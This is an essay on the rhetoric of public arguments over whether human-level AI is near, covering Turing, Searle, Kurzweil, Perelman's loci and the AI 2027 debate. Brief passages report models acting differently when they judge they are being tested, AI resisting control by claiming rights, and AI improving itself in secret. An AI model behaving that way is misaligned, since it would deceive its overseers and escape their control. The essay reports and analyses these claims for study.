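# Rhetorical strategies in public arguments about whether human-level artificial intelligence is near

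## What the dispute is about and how its arguments can be analysed

Since the middle of the twentieth century, scientists, philosophers, business people and journalists have argued in public about whether machines will soon match human intelligence. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed what became the dispute's best-known test, which counts a computer as intelligent if it can pass for a person in a typed conversation. By the late 1970s some researchers claimed that their programs already understood simple English stories. The American philosopher John Searle replied in 1980 that no computer understands anything merely by running a program. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that computers would pass Turing's test in 2029, according to the Human Life Review. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen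 Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", as quoted in the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026).

Human-level AI, now commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though the term has no agreed definition. Proponents argue that it is near or already here, and they include both people who welcome it and people who dread it. Sceptics hold that it is distant, impossible or ill-defined. Both camps use rhetoric, which to scholars of argument means the ways an argument wins an audience's agreement and does not imply dishonesty.

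### Five claims in one debate

Speakers in this debate often slide between five claims:

- Human-level AI is possible: somebody could build it, at some time.
- It is near: somebody will build it within years or a few decades.
- It is already here.
- Such a machine would have a mind: it would understand, or be conscious, as people are.
- Such a machine would be dangerous.

Stephen Law, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that conscious machines are possible but takes no view on when they might arrive. In his thought experiment, described in NDTV's *Could Machines Become Conscious?*, tiny artificial devices replace the neurons of a human brain over the course of a year, each doing exactly what the old neuron did. The person goes on thinking and talking as before. Law sees no obvious reason why consciousness should have faded, so if the argument works, a machine can be conscious. Such a brain would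 also be human-level, because it could do whatever the original could. But the argument doesn't address when anyone will be able to make the devices, so a reader could accept all of it and still expect to wait centuries.

Claiming that AGI is near is also different from claiming that it has arrived, and the two claims need different evidence. Earlier in 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described himself as "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI "within the next couple years", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. By September he was saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Someone who predicts AGI in two years needs to show how fast machines are improving and how far they have to go. Claiming that it has arrived requires a test and an existing machine that passes it, and the AGI Society pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had named one.

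A speaker can also claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived without claiming that it has a mind. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, an investor in OpenAI, declared in 2026 that "AGI is here, now" and defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out". In *Greenland and the limits of Artificial General Intelligence*, the investor and AI scientist Lewis Liu quotes both phrases to dispute them and considers the label damaging. Sequoia's definition concerns what software gets done, so anyone who accepts it can still deny that the software understands or feels anything.

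As for mind and danger, the patient in Law's story ends the year as a conscious machine but is no more dangerous than before. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argues for the reverse combination, danger without consciousness. He denies that AI systems can be conscious, yet he calls control of a system more capable than all of humanity "an immense challenge", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can AI bots become conscious?* (2026). He adds that control may be impossible if the system believes it is conscious and entitled to rights, so on his account the belief is dangerous whether or not it is true.

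Some people hold both claims. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of current AI, told The Telegraph in October 2026 that AI is already conscious and that people are in serious trouble unless they make it care about them, as reported in the Slovenian newspaper Slovenske novice's *»Boter umetne inteligence« opozarja*. His evidence for consciousness was that models behave differently when they judge that they are being tested. The dangers he listed included engineered viruses and cyberattacks, neither of which requires AI to be conscious, so refuting his claim about consciousness would not refute that part of his warning.

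The claims that human-level AI is near or already here both assume that it is possible, so a proof of impossibility would defeat all three claims. Proving that it is possible would still not show that it is near or here.

### Two meanings of "strong AI"

The term "strong AI" has done more than most to blur these lines. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, distinguished "weak" AI, which treats the computer as a powerful tool for studying the mind, from "strong" AI, which claims that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states, and that its program thereby explains how people think.

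His target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. A man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Did he eat it? The program could answer no, although the story never says so, and some researchers took this to show that it understood. Searle then imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, a language he cannot read, and a rulebook in English for matching one set of symbols to another by shape alone. He follows the rules so well that people outside take his answers for those of a native speaker. He still understands no Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

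1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle's argument has a narrow target, whether or not step 2 survives the many objections to it. He accepted weak AI and believed that machines can think. Brains are machines in his view, and an artificial machine with the same causal powers would think too. For questions about dates, it matters more that the room's answers in his story are as good as a native speaker's. His argument is therefore compatible with a computer matching people at every intellectual task next year, though he would say that the computer understood nothing.

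In popular use, "strong AI" means something else. *Strong and weak AI narratives* (Bory, Natale and Katzenbach, 2024) credits the distinction between strong and weak AI to Searle, but describes strong or "general" AI as the replication of all human intellectual functions, and weak or "narrow" AI as software for particular domains such as chess or face recognition. This distinction concerns range of ability, whereas Searle's was between having a mind and simulating one, and a machine with an unlimited range of abilities could fall on either side of his. The paper's "strong AI narratives" include stories about conscious machines, machines that surpass people, and wars between machines and people. That grouping is reasonable for a study of what people imagine, but it puts three of the five claims under one heading. In one of the paper's cases, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine concluded in 2022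 that Google's language model LaMDA was sentient. The paper treats the episode as the start of a public debate about whether language models were moving towards strong AI, though sentience and breadth of ability are separate matters.

The double meaning of "strong AI" makes a bad argument easy to miss. A sceptic might argue that Searle refuted strong AI, that human-level AI is strong AI, and that human-level AI is therefore a long way off. The conclusion does not follow, because "strong AI" means different things in the two premises. Proponents can make the same mistake by reasoning that an AI that does everything we do is strong AI and therefore has a mind. Some of them do believe that the right behaviour guarantees understanding, as Kurzweil maintained against Searle, but that is a philosophical thesis that needs its own defence.

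### Tools from *The New Rhetoric*

The most useful vocabulary for describing how such arguments persuade comes from outside computing. It was developed by Chaïm Perelman, a Belgian philosopher who also held a doctorate in law, and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca in *The New Rhetoric*, published in French in 1958 and in English in 1969. According to ICAR's *Values 1*, an entry in a French laboratory's online dictionary of argumentation, Perelman had set out to find a logic of value judgements and concluded, to his own surprise, that there is none. No calculation can rank justice above utility or utility above justice. Yet judges, voters and families give reasons for such rankings every day, and some of the reasons are better than others. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca therefore collected real arguments from law, politics, philosophy and journalism and tried to work out how people make them.

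They start from the idea that an argument always has an audience. A proof in geometry holds whoever reads it, but people argue to win or strengthen somebody's agreement, which comes in degrees. A man selling his house will talk about the school to a couple with small children and about the quiet street to a retired buyer, and both claims may be true.

So a speaker has to begin from something the audience already grants. At a town meeting about a speed limit, a speaker can open with children walking to school, a premise nobody in the hall will contest, and then move to the contested question of whether a lower limit would protect them. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca divided these starting points into those about what is real (facts, accepted truths and presumptions) and those about what is preferable (values, rankings of values and what they called loci).

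A locus (Latin for "place"; the Greek word is topos) is a very general premise about what is preferable that many particular arguments rely on. Together, the loci are a store of premises that anyone who wants to persuade must draw on "whether he likes it or not", a phrase that *The Renaissance Roots Of Perelman's Rhetoric* (1998) quotes from the book. The dictionary entry lists the five most common loci, but the everyday examples are not from the entry.

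| Locus | General premise | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More is better, or counts for more | Choosing the restaurant that is full |
| Quality | The unique or rare counts for more than the common | Saving the one photograph of a grandmother from a fire and leaving the books |
| Order | What comes earlier ranks above what comes later | Trusting the oldest bakery in town |
| Existence | The actual ranks above the merely possible | Taking the job on offer instead of waiting for a better one |
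| Essence | What best embodies its kind deserves the highest value within it | Giving the prize at a dog show to the most typical spaniel |

Loci can conflict. A crowd outside a restaurant is a reason to eat there under the locus of quantity, but a reason to go elsewhere for a diner who values places nobody else has found. This is one reason two sides can look at the same machine and both feel that common sense supports them.

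Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca reserved the word "locus" for premises about value, but also allowed that their techniques for arguing about facts could be called loci. ICAR recommends dropping the restriction. The narrow sense has an advantage for analysing arguments about AI, however, because it reveals an unstated premise. Whether a machine performs more operations per second than a brain is a question of fact. To conclude that the machine is therefore more intelligent, one must also accept that more operations count for more. This premise is the locus of quantity, and audiences often accept it without noticing.

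The book's other main distinction is between association and dissociation. Association links things that the audience has kept apart, so that the audience's trust in one passes to the other. For example, "The new café will be good, because the family that runs it also runs the bakery by the station" links the café to the bakery through a common cause. Analogies and examples work in the same general way.

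Dissociation splits one notion into two and ranks one part above the other. People usually resort to it when they face a contradiction. For example, a hospital patient whose friend of ten years fails to visit may keep believing that friends help each other by deciding that this one was never a *real* friend. According to the dictionary entry, "this is a car" may state a fact, but "this is a real car" can only be a judgement of value. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic, uses dissociation in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* when he objects that people who rely on benchmark scores confuse "increasingly sophisticated approximations of intelligence with intelligence itself". He divides what machines display into an approximation and the real thing, and ranks the real thing higher.

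### Warnick's study of the Kurzweil controversy

In 2004 the communication scholar Barbara Warnick applied these tools to the debate about AI in "Rehabilitating AI: Argument Loci and the Case for Artificial Intelligence", published in the journal *Argumentation*. She asked what structures and strategies people used to argue for and against the possibility of human-level AI in the near future. Her abstract also calls this dispute a controversy about strong AI.

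She studied the argument that followed Kurzweil's book, from 1999 through 2002. Her references include reviews in *Science*, *The Spectator*, *Psychology Today* and a science fiction magazine, as well as the computer scientist Bill Joy's *Wired* essay, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". They also include a 2000 event at Stanford titled "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", a panel at Washington National Cathedral, a live web chat, and a 2002 volume, *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, that set Kurzweil against his critics. Because a reviewer for *Science* and a questioner in a web chat write for different readers, this material suits a theory that starts from audiences.

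Warnick's central thesis is that Kurzweil's book used implicit anticipatory refutation, meaning that it answered objections before anyone had raised them and without announcing that it was doing so, in order to overturn the prevailing ranking of values around AI. Her abstract names the means:

- metaphorical language
- a reversal of the usual preference for the natural over the artificial
- appeals to a paradigm case, an agreed clear example from which one argues to disputed cases by likeness
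- the loci of quantity and essence

She then looked for the points where the two sides' arguments met and found them in opposing loci, in dissociations and in casuistic reasoning, which settles a hard case by comparing it with easier ones. She also drew from the responses to the book a set of topoi that she considered characteristic of the rhetoric of technology advocacy.

A close study of one controversy can show that a strategy exists, how its parts fit together and how opponents replied. A reader who has seen one reversal analysed will recognise the next. But one case can't show how common a strategy is. Before saying that certain topoi are characteristic of technology advocacy in general, we would want to compare the Kurzweil affair with other cases, such as the promotion of nuclear power or of the early web, and check that the same topoi are less common where nobody is promoting anything.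 The sample is also skewed, because it formed around a single, unusually energetic author and because Warnick retrieved at least three of the documents she cites from Kurzweil's own website, which hosted his critics too but was still one party's archive.

She was also studying a forecast. Kurzweil's date was three decades away when he published it, so readers could judge only his reasons. By September 2026 part of the dispute was about a product that people could use, and her categories may need additions to cover claims that human-level AI has already arrived. Analysing texts also cannot show how the texts affected readers. "Rehabilitating", in her title, describes what Kurzweil's arguments were designed to do for AI's reputation. Surveys and experiments would be needed to find out whether readers came away with a better opinion of AI or expected human-level AI sooner.

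### Strategies, fallacies and truth

Identifying a strategy describes an argument, whereas calling the argument a fallacy judges that its premises appear to support its conclusion but do not. People who have just learned the names of strategies tend to assume that naming one already shows the argument to be fallacious. Opinions about which strategies are fallacies have also changed over time. According to *The Renaissance Roots Of Perelman's Rhetoric*, Rudolph Agricola, a fifteenth-century scholar of argument, might well have rejected dissociation as a fallacy, whereas Perelman put it at the centre of his theory.

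Dissociation can be sound. An oar half under water looks bent but feels straight, so people distinguish how it looks from how it is, and they can check by pulling it out. The distinction is sound because its criterion does not depend on the conclusion. Marcus's contrast between intelligence and its approximations can be judged the same way. If he can say what intelligence would do that an approximation would not, the distinction is useful and somebody can test a machine against it. If "real" intelligence turned out to mean only "the kind machines lack", no machine could ever count as evidence against him. Recognising the dissociation shows a reader what to check but does not settle which case applies.

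Fallacy labels need the same care, because whether a reply is fallacious depends on what it was answering. TechTalks' *Wisdom beyond AI doom and acceleration* (2024) objects to a familiar reply by AI's defenders, that humans make mistakes too and nobody concludes that humans cannot reason. It calls this *tu quoque* ("you too"), the fallacy of answering a criticism by pointing out that the critic has the same fault. The label fits if the defender means to excuse the machine's errors or to prove that it reasons. But if the original objection was that a system which makes mistakes cannot be reasoning, the reply is a good one, because human error is a counterexample to that premise. The reply still leaves open whether the machine reasons.

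A fallacy charge carries more weight when it identifies the faulty step, because readers can then examine that step themselves. Both sides of the dispute over Searle's Chinese room have made such charges. The philosopher Jack Copeland objects that Searle moves from "the man in the room does not understand Chinese" to "nothing there understands Chinese", although what is true of a part need not be true of the whole. Searle had already argued that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, so that no larger system remained outside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. He also accused those who credit the whole system with understanding of begging the question, that is, of assuming what they needed to prove.

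Analysing the rhetoric of an argument does not settle whether its conclusion is true. A weak argument from 1999 that a computer would pass a demanding Turing test in 2029 will still be weak if one does, and a reasonable argument for the same prediction may still turn out to be wrong. Showing that a case for nearness uses metaphor and the locus of quantity removes one reason to believe in nearness only if the case depends on them, and it is not evidence for a later date.

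The same restraint has to apply to both sides, which is hard because people tend to notice the devices of those they disagree with. A sceptic who finds the phrase "spiritual machines" in Kurzweil's title loaded should also look at the wording of Searle, who found it hard to imagine how anyone "not in the grip of an ideology" could find his opponents' reply plausible. Searle's phrase is an effective device because it invites readers to join the people who see clearly. Deleting it leaves his argument unchanged, so it is no reason to accept or reject the argument. Kurzweil's argument should likewise be judged with its metaphors removed.

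Commercial interests should also be treated the same way on both sides. The Los Angeles Times columnist who reported Suleyman's criticism of Anthropic noted that Microsoft is both a competitor of Anthropic and one of its largest customers, but still took the criticism seriously. Huang sells the chips AI runs on, which is a reason to ask him for a test of AGI. Liu, who denies that AGI has arrived, should have to provide a test too, and he partly does. He showed several models a Wikipedia page about a real crisis over Greenland, and all of them responded that it was fabricated. This is a fair objection to claims that AGI has arrived if AGI is defined as the ability to figure things out. How much it counts against claims that use other definitions, or that concern later models, depends on what those definitions require and how those models perform.

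## Refuting an opponent before and after he speaks

Much of the public argument over human-level AI consists of replies to objections. Some are anticipatory refutations, made before anyone has objected. In the open form, the speaker states the objection and then answers it. A girl who wants a dog might tell her parents, "You'll say that nobody will walk it in winter, but I'll take it out before school." She could also use the implicit form, which gives the answer without stating the objection, by mentioning at dinner that her best friend walks a terrier at seven every morning, even in snow.

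The open form is easier to check because readers can see whether the author has stated the objection fairly and whether the reply answers it. With the implicit form, readers may lose a doubt without noticing what it was or whether they had read any reason to drop it.

### Turing's nine objections

Turing (1950) used the open form in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would do so well at his test, the imitation game, that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling machine from human after five minutes of questions. He then listed nine objections to his view and answered each one.

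| Objection | What the objector claims | Turing's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Theological | Thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God gave only to people | An omnipotent God could give a soul to an elephant, or to a machine |
| Heads in the sand | Thinking machines would be dreadful, so let us hope they cannot exist | This needs consolation more than refutation |
| Mathematical | Results in logic show that any given machine must fail on some questions | Nobody has proved that people are free of such limits |
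| Consciousness | A machine that feels nothing is not thinking, whatever it writes | We have only behaviour to go on with other people too |
| Various disabilities | A machine will never be kind, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream | People are generalising from the crude machines they have seen |
| Lady Lovelace's | A machine can do only what we know how to order it to do | Machines often surprise their programmers, and a machine could learn |
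| Continuity of the nervous system | The brain does not work in separate steps, as a digital computer does | An interrogator could not exploit the difference |
| Informality of behaviour | No set of rules covers everything people do, so people are not machines | People can obey laws of nature without following rules of conduct |
| Extrasensory perception | A telepathic person could outguess the machine | Put the players in a "telepathy-proof room" |

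The fourth objection came from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In a 1949 lecture he had said that no machine equals a brain until it can write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it has written it. Turing quoted him at length and then reasoned roughly as follows:

1. If nothing a machine says or does can show that it thinks, then the only way to be sure is to be the machine.
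2. By the same standard, the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person.
3. Hardly anyone lives by that standard. We follow a "polite convention that everyone thinks".
4. So people who reject the standard should accept the imitation game as a test.

Turing also answered Jefferson with an imaginary oral examination in which a machine defends its sonnet. Asked why it wrote "a summer's day" and not "a spring day", the machine answers that the line would not scan. It admits that "a winter's day" would scan, but says nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Jefferson had called artificial signalling "an easy contrivance". Turing did not know whether Jefferson would still regard these answers as signalling, but he doubted that Jefferson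 would call them easy.

The fourth step does not follow from the other three. We credit other people with thoughts partly because of what they say, but also because they have brains and bodies like ours. So Jefferson could reject the extreme standard and still want more from a machine than good answers. His condition also concerned why the machine wrote the sonnet, while the examination tests what the machine can say about the sonnet. Turing allowed that consciousness is mysterious but thought his question could be answered without solving the mystery. He was right if the question is about ability, since a machine that passed this examination would have the ability whatever it felt.

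The objections and replies take up nearly half of the paper, according to Jack Copeland's introduction to it. Copeland quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who recalled that Turing meant the paper less as a contribution to philosophy than "as propaganda" and read parts of it aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle. Stating nine objections to his own view makes Turing seem to have thought it through, and a reader who arrives with one of the nine finds that he has already considered it. He also improves some objections before answering them, offering "a better variant" of Lady Lovelace's, for example. He even calls the argument from extrasensory perception "quite a strong one", because he believed that the evidence for telepathy was overwhelming. Few scientists would grant that now, but it makes him look willing to concede a point.

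But whoever writes such a list decides what goes on it. Turing admits that people seldom state the heads-in-the-sand objection openly, so including it attributes a motive to his opponents and leaves him no argument to answer. A later paper, *God, souls, and Turing*, argues that he dismissed the theological objection too easily. In 1956 the computing pioneers Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised an objection that isn't among the nine. They argued that a machine could in principle pass the test by looking up every reply in an enormous table of possible conversations, which nobody would call thinking. Copeland answers that no such table could exist in the actual world, and that Turing needed his test to work only there.

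None of the nine objections Turing answers is that machines may well think one day, but not within fifty years. Even if all nine replies succeed, they defend only the possibility of thinking machines, not the date. Turing wrote that if he had convincing positive arguments, he would not have taken such pains to point out the fallacies in contrary views. His case for the date is a separate and much shorter estimate. He guessed that a billion digits of storage would be enough, and calculated that sixty programmers, each writing a thousand digits a day, might fill it in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". The nine replies do not support this estimate, so a reader who cares about the date would need to check it separately.

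### Answers to unstated objections

Warnick argued that Kurzweil refuted objections in advance in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* without announcing it. Searle quotes and reports enough of the book in his April 1999 review in *The New York Review of Books* to suggest how this can work. The examples here come from that review, not from Warnick's study.

One device is the rhetorical question. Kurzweil describes simulated sexual partners and asks "who's to say" that such a partner isn't a real, albeit virtual, person. The obvious objection is that a simulation of a person is not a person. Kurzweil doesn't answer this objection, but his question makes anyone who raises it seem to claim an authority that nobody has.

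Another way to answer an objection in advance is to predict that it will die out. According to Searle, Kurzweil predicted that machines would say they were conscious and that people would come to accept it, but did not claim to know that they would be conscious. In 1950 Turing had similarly predicted that by the end of the century one could speak of thinking machines "without expecting to be contradicted". Even if the sceptics' opinion does go out of fashion, that is no reason to think it wrong. Kurzweil conceded as much in ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002), an online discussion with some of his critics, where he called the coming acceptance of machine consciousness "a political and psychological prediction, not necessarily an ontological one".

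Kurzweil also predicted that once a computer had won at chess, people would say that chess had never mattered much. Anyone who later said so would seem to be reacting as he had foreseen. This comes close to the open form, since he more or less states the objection, but he explains why people will make it instead of saying what is wrong with it.

In a later book, Kurzweil used the open form. His chapter "Response to Critics" gives each objection a name, such as "The Criticism from Failure Rates" or "The Criticism from Holism", so readers can at least see what he is answering. But the chapter opens with Arthur C. Clarke's maxim that a scientist who calls something impossible is "very probably wrong", which encourages readers to discount a whole class of objections before reading any of them. A web page that excerpts the chapter is titled *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists,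 and victims of negativity bias)*, which describes the critics without answering them.

### Searle against Kurzweil, move by move

Searle's review opened with a summary that, after a page on computing power, turned to Kurzweil's most startling predictions: people would download their minds onto hardware, replace their bodies atom by atom and keep backup copies in case of accidents. Searle added dry questions of his own, such as who would own his house if he made a million copies of himself. He quoted the book extensively, so readers could see that he hadn't invented these claims. Still, a summary that leads with downloaded minds and virtual sex prepares readers to find Kurzweil eccentric before they read any of his reasons.

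Searle then conceded what looked like the main question to his opponent, assuming for the sake of argument that computers "both can and will do everything he says they can and will do". The concession made him look generous without weakening his case, because he meant to show that capability was irrelevant to what he cared about, human consciousness and cognition. It also let him avoid arguing about engineering with a successful engineer.

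His next move adapted the Chinese Room to chess. A man who does not know the game sits in a locked room and receives symbols that, unknown to him, represent positions on a board. He looks them up in a rulebook and passes other symbols out. If the rulebook is good enough, he wins. The argument runs:

1. The man could run a winning chess program by following the rulebook.
2. He would not thereby understand chess.
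3. A computer running the program has nothing relevant that the man lacks.
4. Therefore no computer understands chess merely by running a program.

Searle then accused Kurzweil of confusing simulating a mental process with duplicating it, and compared a simulated mind to a simulated stomach. He also distinguished two senses of "intelligence". In the psychological sense, he is more intelligent than his dog because he has mental processes that the dog lacks, and a machine has no intelligence at all. In a looser sense, which depends on how people use the machine, a chess computer can be more intelligent than a champion because "it can produce better results". Searle called this second sense "perfectly legitimate".

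Kurzweil answered in a letter that The New York Review of Books printed in May. He first accused Searle of caricature: "Had I written the book he describes, I would attack it also." His most substantial complaint was that Searle had presented the book as an extended reflection on the growth of computing power. Kurzweil considered such power necessary but not sufficient, and his main thesis was that engineers would learn how to organise it by studying the brain in microscopic detail. The complaint is partly fair, because Searle had left out the plan to reverse-engineer the brain, though he had reported that Kurzweil thought brute force inadequate on its own.

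Kurzweil made several replies to the Chinese Room argument at once. He wrote that the man is only the central processing unit, and that the understanding lies in the whole system, spread across the program and the billions of notes the man would need to make. As he put it, "I understand English, but none of my neurons do." The roboticist Hans Moravec made the same point in his own letter to the magazine, *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999* (1999). He estimated that the man would need perhaps 50,000 years of rote work for each second of intelligent conversation, and located the understanding in "the changing pattern of symbols" on all that paper. These estimates make the room seem less like a man with a book and more like something vast whose workings we can't picture. That gives us a reason to distrust our intuition that nothing in the room understands, but it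 doesn't show that something does.

Kurzweil also called the argument circular, because Searle had said of the man that "he is just a computer" and then concluded that computers do not understand. Searle did write that phrase in the review, but his argument does not depend on it. He replied that he doesn't know Chinese and would not learn it by following the rules, which a reader can accept without believing anything about computers. Kurzweil next argued that a system cannot answer questions convincingly in Chinese without understanding Chinese, because a competent questioner would expose it. This argument was itself circular, since the dispute was over whether convincing answers guarantee understanding.

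Kurzweil and Searle each accused the other of caricature, with some justification. Kurzweil wrote that on Searle's view nothing can be conscious unless it squirts neurotransmitters "or some other specific biological process". Searle quoted his own review, which allowed that an artificial brain with a different chemistry might be conscious if it had the same causal powers. Kurzweil had also proposed a third category between simulation and the real thing, the "functionally equivalent re-creation". Searle asked which function it was supposed to match. His example was a pocket calculator, which gives the same answers to sums as he does but has none of the thoughts he has while working them out. Kurzweil could have said which function he meant, but he did not do so in his letter.

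Searle then listed five of the book's claims, most of them with page references, and noted that Kurzweil had disputed none of them. Kurzweil, he wrote, "concedes by his silence" that the summary was right. This argument has some force on the question of accuracy, because someone who complains of distortion ought to say which claims are distorted, but it is weak support for anything larger. Kurzweil had written that a letter was too short to untangle everything, had directed readers to a longer reply on his website, and had said outright that the letter didn't go into consciousness. The magazine printed Searle's answer beneath the letter, so Kurzweil had no chance to respond to it there.

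Even if Searle's Chinese Room argument is sound, the computers Kurzweil predicted could still arrive on schedule, and Searle had already assumed that they would. Sceptics who cite the argument against a forecast of capability are therefore misapplying it. It would refute the claim that such a machine must have a mind, and with it the hope of surviving as software. Searle did comment on timing, but only for conscious machines. He thought we were "most unlikely" to produce consciousness artificially in nonbiological materials until science understands how brains cause it.

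Kurzweil's letter also ended with a claim about capability. Setting Searle's arguments "aside", he predicted that nonbiological intelligence would expand vastly in breadth and subtlety, which Searle did not dispute.

### A proof of impossibility

A sceptic can refute a forecast of capability outright only by showing that nobody can build the machine. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offered what they took to be a proof of something close to this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. According to its abstract, creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and any system built in the short run is at best a decoy.

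A problem is intractable if the computing time it needs grows so fast with its size that realistic computers could solve only small cases. An intractable problem may still be solvable in principle, but if human-level AI were intractable, forecasts of its early arrival would be very doubtful.

The proof concerns an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions and tries to obtain a human-like AI by learning from data. The data are pairs, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, restates her task before criticising the proof. Given a way of drawing such pairs and a limit on the program's length, she must have a reasonable chance of finding a program A for which

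Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B_s is the set of behaviours that suit that situation, and B is the set of all available behaviours. The margin ε(n) may shrink as the size n of the situations grows, though only gradually. In words, the program has to do slightly better than choosing at random. If two behaviours out of ten are suitable, random choice succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and Ingenia's program must beat that by the margin. The bar is very low, and this gives the argument its power: if even this much is intractable, so is anything more like a person. The reasoning then runs:

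1. Making a human-like AI from data requires solving this problem, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning.
2. Anyone with an efficient method for AI-by-Learning could use it to solve a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, efficiently.
3. Perfect-vs-Chance has no efficient solution.
4. Therefore nobody can efficiently make a human-like AI from data.

Each example in Perfect-vs-Chance pairs a string of zeros and ones with a label, 0 or 1. The task is to say which of two cases holds, given a guarantee that one does: either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The idea behind premise 2 is that if Ingenia's method worked on these examples, she could run it and see whether it found a program that beat chance. Premise 3 rests on a 2022 result in complexity theory, which Guerzhoy accepts.

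He attacks premise 2. To solve Perfect-vs-Chance, Ingenia's method must learn from any source of examples that a computer can generate efficiently. To make a human-like AI, it only has to learn from human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure. People playing chess, for instance, mostly make legal moves. A method could exploit such structure and still fail on labels produced by a cryptographic hash function, whose output nobody can feasibly trace back to its input. If AI-by-Learning means learning from any source, premise 2 holds but premise 1 is false, since imitating people doesn't require learning everything. If it means learning from human behaviour, premise 1 is plausible but nobody has proved premise 2. The argument has the same fault as the one from the two meanings of "strong AI".

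Guerzhoy supports this with a reduction to absurdity. The mathematics of the proof doesn't change if "human behaviour" is replaced throughout with "labelled photographs from ImageNet", a standard collection for testing image recognition. The proof would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks have learned to do it. It would also show that learning to tell bright images from dark ones is intractable, although that task is trivial.

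Van Rooij and colleagues stress how much easier they made things for Ingenia, so they could reply that if she fails under ideal conditions, real engineers should do no better. Guerzhoy answers that they may also have made her task harder in one respect, by requiring her to learn from sources that have nothing to do with people. One could also argue that human behaviour includes the hard cases, because people can carry out any algorithm. Guerzhoy doubts that they can, because they can hold so little in mind at once. When they use pen and paper, the written steps may make the algorithm easier to learn.

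I think his objection refutes the proof but not its conclusion. He says he has not shown that human behaviour is learnable, and that nobody has proved human-level AI inevitable. Future work might find a feature of human behaviour that makes it as hard to learn as the worst cases. Even then, the result would apply only to machines that learn from examples of human behaviour.

Two Dutch publications reported the result differently. Neerlandistiek (2024), a site on language and literature, covered a workshop where van Rooij presented the theorem and said that it holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers routinely make such assumptions. Convolutional neural networks, for example, succeed with photographs partly because their design suits natural images. The trade publication Computable left out this qualification and reported that there will never be enough computing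 power to create human-level AI through machine learning. Someone who read only that version would not know which premise to question.

### Two camps look for common ground

In April 2025, two widely read publications presented opposing views of AI's future. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, described a rapid route to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

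At first the two sides replied to each other in the usual way. The AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, responded with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which called the biggest disagreement "paradigmatic". The team expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, after which the other side's calculations of what it couldn't do would no longer matter. In a guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why a middle ground was hard to find and how difficult it is to understand one worldview while committed to another.

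In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a statement from his conversations with both sides, and the others rewrote it until each was satisfied that it represented their views. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) was published that November.

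They first defined "strong AGI" as systems that can learn, adapt, generalise, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Both camps agreed that AI will be a normal technology until something like that exists, and that it will be at least as important as the internet. The table lists other points of agreement beside the remaining differences, as published by Asterisk magazine.

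| Question | Both camps | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Probably not before 2029 | Median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not any time soon |
| How would it arrive? | If it came and spread within a decade, the results would not be normal | Progress accelerates sharply once AI automates AI research | Through a feedback loop with the real world, which limits the pace |
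| What do benchmark scores show? | AI will soon match experts on most existing tests, but a gap remains between scores and real-world usefulness | Some tests are important evidence about automating AI research | High scores do not mean that the underlying job is easy to automate |
| Will AI be reliable at everyday tasks? | It may still fail at booking a flight in 2029 | Probably within ten years | Likely to take much longer |
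| Can developers make AI behave as people intend? | Not yet, so nobody should rely on this alone | Essential for strong AGI, because other controls will fail | Helpful, alongside other controls |
| What if AI improves itself rapidly in secret? | It would be dangerous | They expect rapid self-improvement | Outside bottlenecks could prevent it |

They also agreed that AI should not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, that developers should be open about safety and accept independent audits, that governments need more technical expertise, and that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good.

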